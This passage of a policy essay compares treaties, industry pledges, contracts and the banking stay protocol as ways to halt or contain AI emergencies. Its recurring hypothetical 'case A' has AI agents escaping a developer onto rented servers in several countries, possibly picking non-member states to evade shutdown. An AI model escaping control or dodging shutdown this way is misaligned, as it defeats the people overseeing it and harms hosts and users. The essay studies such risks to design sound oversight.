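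Smaller countries may object to who writes the rules. Few of them have frontier developers, so they would mostly receive notices and bear the disruption. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China can together amend the terms for every party without the others' consent. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version is fairer, because any party can reject an amendment.

A fair agreement should let one party reject new duties for itself without blocking them for the others. It should also give smaller countries something they need. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for examining incidents. These would let X's government check a developer's account of what its agents did, which it probably couldn't do alone. Countries without developers also gain from the duty to notify, as Australia would have after the Medicare incident.

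### An alarm that nobody can check

A government may accept an agreement's rules and still doubt a warning that an emergency is happening. Wilkinson and colleagues report that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each assume the other is hiding chips. If the parties can't agree on how many chips exist, they are unlikely to agree within an hour that an AI system is out of control.

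The best reply is to require less proof while limiting what the host may do. Under the model clause, the developer's claim only has to match the host's rental records, a check that reveals nothing about the weights. If the developer is lying, the host has cut off one customer's servers for at most two days and still has the disks.

That reply doesn't work for Article XII, which would permit a military strike based on evidence that other states may have no time to examine. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming to have strong intelligence that it held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards. Evidence about a secret training run could be just as wrong, and the parties would have promised not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's other conditions.

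### Shutdowns as economic weapons

After the June suspension, French politicians feared that one country could "unplug" another. A treaty could make this easier by giving a government an agreed pretext. That government might describe a rival's best AI service as dangerous, have it shut down for a week and let its own companies take the customers. With the mutual switches in MIRI's draft, each side could do permanent economic damage to the other, by mistake or during a trade dispute.

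The model clause is hard to use this way because only the developer can invoke it, and only against its own agents. A government can't use it to shut down a service that a rival provides to paying customers. A developer could still get a competitor's servers disconnected by falsely claiming that its agents were running on them, but the host's records should show that the claim was false. Automatic expiry and compensation limit what anyone could gain from misusing the clause.

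A warning can also give other countries an excuse to punish the sender, as South Africa found. The parties could promise not to restrict trade because of an emergency notice unless they publish their reasons within 48 hours. The health regulations have a comparable rule for countries that disrupt travel or trade, but it didn't prevent the flight bans on South Africa. A promise not to use the notice itself as grounds for a fine might be easier to keep.

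### Should a treaty authorise attacks?

Critics of Article XII can argue that it would make attacks more likely by making them seem legitimate. A government that wanted to destroy a rival's data centre could cite the treaty and would claim to have met its conditions. Its allies would already have promised to accept any action that met them.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will use force anyway if they believe their survival is at stake, and that similar treaties usually leave this implicit. They think an explicit article would deter violations better and let the parties set limits on the use of force, such as requiring a public statement of its aim and banning the annexation of territory. Their argument is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, because a limited attack is better than an unlimited one and governments could avoid an attack if they knew what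 would provoke it.

But the limits depend mostly on the attacker's own judgement, and the article would apply even to states that never joined, whose consent a treaty can't supply. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but bombing a training run that might eventually produce something dangerous would go far beyond that.

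States can avoid the problem by leaving the use of force out of their agreement. Each party could agree to act only on its own territory and only on machines that its own law covers, as the model clause provides. Such an agreement could not compel a hostile state, but that state would not have signed Article XII either.

### Starting with a few countries

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages. A narrow agreement could begin without the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues think the most practical starting point for response teams is allied countries whose institutes already work together. The same countries could adopt a clause on disconnecting servers.

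Gaps in membership would matter even if members hosted most of the world's rented servers. Suppose they hosted 80%, and the agents in case A chose three countries independently, each with probability proportional to its number of servers. On average, members would host 80% of the affected servers, but all three countries would be members only about 51% of the time (0.8³). Agents that knew about the agreement could deliberately choose non-members.

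Even so, disconnecting most of the servers would leave the agents with less computing power, and members could still block traffic from the rest. A small group could also use drills to find out whether the hosts answer at night and whether thirty minutes is long enough. Countries that stayed out could join later, once they had seen how often the members used the clause and who paid for mistakes.

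## Agreements that bind developers

In the model clause for case A, a developer's duty officer sends the notice and the hosts' staff disconnect the servers, while governments mostly give permission. Companies could promise one another much of this without waiting for a treaty. Some already have agreements with rivals, governments and customers, but these help in an emergency only if they require someone to give notice or to act.

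### One failed test stops everyone

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is a detailed proposal for an agreement between rivals. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers are told about the failure and pause related work of their own.
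4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the work only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Step 3 combines a duty to notify with a duty to act. It also addresses the fear that a careful developer will lose its lead by stopping, since its rivals must stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause:

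- Public pressure. Each developer decides for itself, and the public criticises those that carry on.
- A collective agreement. The developers promise one another to pause under stated conditions.
- A shared auditor. One auditor tests everyone's models, and all the developers have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- A law. The state requires the tests and the pause.

Under the collective agreement or the shared auditor, one mistaken test result stops every developer, so the unilateralist's curse applies too. The developers could limit the damage by pausing for a few days while someone repeats the test, and extending the pause only if the model fails again.

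The scheme wouldn't stop the agents in case A, because they come from a finished model. The duty to notify would still help if it made rivals search their own services for the same fault and close any accounts the agents were using. The scheme could be an obstacle in case B, because a system that repairs unknown flaws has to be good at finding them and would probably fail a test for dangerous hacking ability. The developers would need to agree in advance on an exception for defensive use.

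### When competitors agree to do less

Competition law is the main legal obstacle to the collective agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to delay their products can look like an ordinary cartel. Companies that break the law may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

Good intentions aren't a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, because the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

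The question became more pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier" (Perez).

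Public pressure carries the least legal risk, because a developer that hears a warning and decides alone to stop has made no agreement, while a collective promise carries the most. A shared auditor reduces the risk less than it might seem to, since the developers have still agreed to stop together. A law avoids the problem, but it binds only developers within the legislature's jurisdiction.

An emergency clause is easier to defend under competition law than a general pause. Competitors already set joint safety standards in many industries, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A 48-hour halt after a specific, independently confirmed fault restricts competition very little. A duty to send rivals a technical warning restricts it even less, provided the warning doesn't mention prices or launch dates.

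The US government could also remove much of the doubt by sponsoring a voluntary agreement between companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power during the pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. An AI agreement would therefore have to be in place before an emergency.

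### Warnings, assistance and evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum said the agreement was meant to "facilitate" sharing, which suggests that members may send warnings but don't have to. The announcement included no deadline for warnings and no requirement that members stop anything.

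OpenAI made a much bolder promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This is a duty to act, but it would be hard for a rival to rely on. OpenAI judges whether the rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, which the rival's own engineers may disagree about. The Charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the two companies would still have to negotiate what assistance means. Assistance could include computing power, staff or a halt to OpenAI's own training. The promise doesn't oblige the rival to accept help or to tell OpenAI about its progress.

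The commitments of September 2026 are more practical. Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by 15 October the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

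Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, so they can't hold its shares. Accenture's independence is harder to judge because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

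OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord, a later and weaker commitment, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes this first phase will lead to the full version.

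Giving evaluators access may not by itself change what a developer does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, wants evaluators to check specific safety claims and report publicly on whether those claims hold.

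| Commitment | Duty to notify | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, as a collective agreement (proposed) | Yes, to other developers | Yes, to pause |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Apparently not; members may share | No |
| OpenAI's Charter | No | Yes, to stop competing and assist, on terms still to be agreed |
| Embedded evaluators | No general duty to warn others; some assessments become public | To give access, but not to stop a system |

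Embedded evaluators could still help in case A, where the developer may be the only party able to read the agents' logs. An evaluator with the same access could confirm on Friday night that the agents had escaped, or reveal on Monday that the developer had known since Wednesday. Either would require weekend staffing and a contract that lets the evaluator tell foreign hosts or governments. A confidentiality clause written for ordinary reviews might forbid that disclosure.

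### What Washington can ask for

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Perez reports that the agreements carried over when the government turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the original agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. They didn't make the test results public. Developers that signed promised to show the government their models, which is a form of notice, but didn't promise to wait for approval.

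*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

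The 30 days are a maximum, so the framework needn't delay an urgent deployment. In case B, the developer could give the government access that afternoon and release the repair system that night. But the order doesn't require the developer to call, and it sets no deadline for the government's reply. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

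Another part of the order fits case B better. It creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. American hospitals could enrol for emergency repairs through such a body, but foreign hospitals would need something similar in their own countries.

Soon after the testing agreements were made, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though Perez notes that it complied "under protest". The Guardian reported the request on 26 June and the release on 9 July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to the voluntary agreements, since the executive order did not create a power to block a release.

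OpenAI's agreement to this delay is an example of case-by-case consent, though it is less clear how freely OpenAI agreed. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected similar treatment if it refused. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that suspension affects industry compliance. A request backed by an unstated threat can work quickly, but it leaves the developer without agreed limits on the delay or a procedure for ending it.

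### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its other title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

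1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks the controls and has problems corrected.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports.

The companies are supposed to develop standards together at regular meetings, but the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. The controls address the cause of the July attack quite directly, and an auditor might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the agents. But the four layers run from the engineers up to the board, and as Business Standard describes them, none requires a developer to warn a foreign hospital, or a rival whose models may have the same fault.

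Progress since then has been mostly organisational. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead a new task force on AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Because the FTC enforces antitrust law, its chairman is well placed to say which joint safety measures he would tolerate, though his assurances wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

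Officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place.
- By the same day, each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

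These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the White House's announcement, as CNA reports it, includes no penalty for missing a date and no milestone for emergency contacts, shutdown drills or restart conditions.

### Consent in the small print

Millions of ordinary contracts already include standing consent to shutdowns. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer's account as soon as it gives notice, if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else. Google Cloud's terms usually give customers 24 hours to fix a breach of the acceptable use rules, but Google can suspend a customer immediately if the customer's activity could harm other customers or Google's network. Google must lift that suspension once the problem is resolved.

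Such a clause names an actor, a trigger and an act, and Google's also includes a simple condition for restarting. In case A, it would let a host freeze the rented servers without asking the customer or any government. The clause is less protective than the agreements in earlier sections because the host alone decides whether the trigger has been met, nobody outside reviews that decision, and the contract usually limits what the host must pay for a mistake.

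The clause also allows the host to act but doesn't require it to. The developer isn't a party to the contract between the host and its customer, so it can't make the host act under that contract. It could sign its own contract with each large cloud company, requiring the host to do what the model clause only permits. This may be the quickest improvement available in case A, because each contract needs only two companies' lawyers.

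Hosting contracts are much less useful in case B. They let a host switch off a rented server, but customers are normally responsible for repairing the software they run on it. Software licences go further. Microsoft's Windows licence, for example, has users accept automatic updates "without any additional notice", which is standing consent to deployment on hundreds of millions of computers.

Such consent may have limits, as a dispute over a security update shows. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled roughly 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates but received this one anyway. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let the airline pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. A developer in case B that relied on a general update clause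 could face the same claims from a hospital.

Passengers stranded by the cancelled flights had no contract with CrowdStrike. Some also sued the company, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because airline deregulation law barred such claims. Patients are in a similar position when a hospital loses its AI service. The hospital may have agreed to a suspension clause with a software company, which agreed to one with the developer, but the patients agreed to neither. Even people who click "I agree" may not know what they accepted. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students joined a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause.

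These patients have not consented, and asking each of them would be impossible. The law often handles such cases without requiring consent. An electricity company may cut a burning line without first asking every household, and the public relies on regulation to limit that authority. AI contracts could similarly require developers to list essential services, warn them first and keep a backup ready. They could also let a hospital enforce these duties directly against the developer, even if the hospital bought the service through someone else.

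### What banks agreed not to do

Banks have already drafted advance consent for a fast-moving emergency. They trade *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. If one side fails, the contract normally lets the other side *close out*, which means ending the contract immediately and claiming what it is owed. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had about 900,000 derivative contracts, and its trading partners closed out most of them within weeks to protect themselves. The combined effect was to make the collapse more expensive and harder to control.

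Several countries responded with laws that briefly stop partners from closing out when the authorities take over a failing bank. But a court in London might not apply an American law to a contract made under English law. In 2014 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, published the Resolution Stay Protocol to fill this gap. A firm signs it once, and it changes the firm's contracts with everyone else who has signed. If a bank fails, it works roughly as follows:

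1. A public authority takes control of the bank, which starts the *stay*.
2. The bank's trading partners may not close out because of the takeover. In the United States the stay lasts until 5 p.m. on the next business day.
3. The partners keep their other rights, including the right to close out if the bank stops paying them.
4. The authority can use the time to move the contracts to a sound company. If it does, the partners remain bound by them. Otherwise they may close out once the stay ends.

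This is standing consent to hold back, with a public trigger and a short time limit. The eighteen large banks that first agreed to sign did so under pressure from their regulators. Many investment funds refused. By signing, they would have given up a valuable right to leave early, which might have breached their duty to their clients, while funds that hadn't signed could still leave first.

American regulators dealt with this in 2017 by requiring the largest banks to put equivalent terms in their contracts, beginning in 2019. They accepted the protocol as one way to comply. A fund that wanted to keep trading with those banks had to accept the stay. No bank of this size has since gone through such a takeover, so the protocol has not been tested in the emergency it was written for. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy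 it.

A similar stay could help in case A. A developer may hesitate to close its service if customers can cancel their contracts or claim penalties the next morning. Customers could agree not to use those rights for 48 hours after an independent evaluator confirms the emergency, as long as the developer keeps their data available and offers an older model where it safely can.

The protocol also suggests that voluntary AI pledges will be weakest where one company would gain by staying out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to stop developing their most advanced models if they couldn't keep the risks below certain thresholds. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) pointed out that the pledge had no legal force, didn't define the thresholds and didn't cover competitors that hadn't signed. Anthropic was one of the sixteen, and its own promise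 to delay a model now depends partly on its competitors.

American regulators could bind the holdouts in finance because they already supervised the banks. They have no such authority over AI developers, and Executive Order 14409 does not create a licence that could provide it. Congress could require large cloud companies and developers to include emergency terms in their contracts. Until it does, government departments and hospital groups could refuse to buy AI services without those terms. Any developer that wanted their business would then have to accept them.

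The protocol also suggests that voluntary drafts can be useful, since regulators could act more easily once the industry had written terms that worked across borders. The minimum standards that the accord's signatories are due to produce by 31 January 2027 could help in the same way if they include a staffed emergency contact, a time limit for replies and a duty to warn the owners of any system that a developer's agents have entered.
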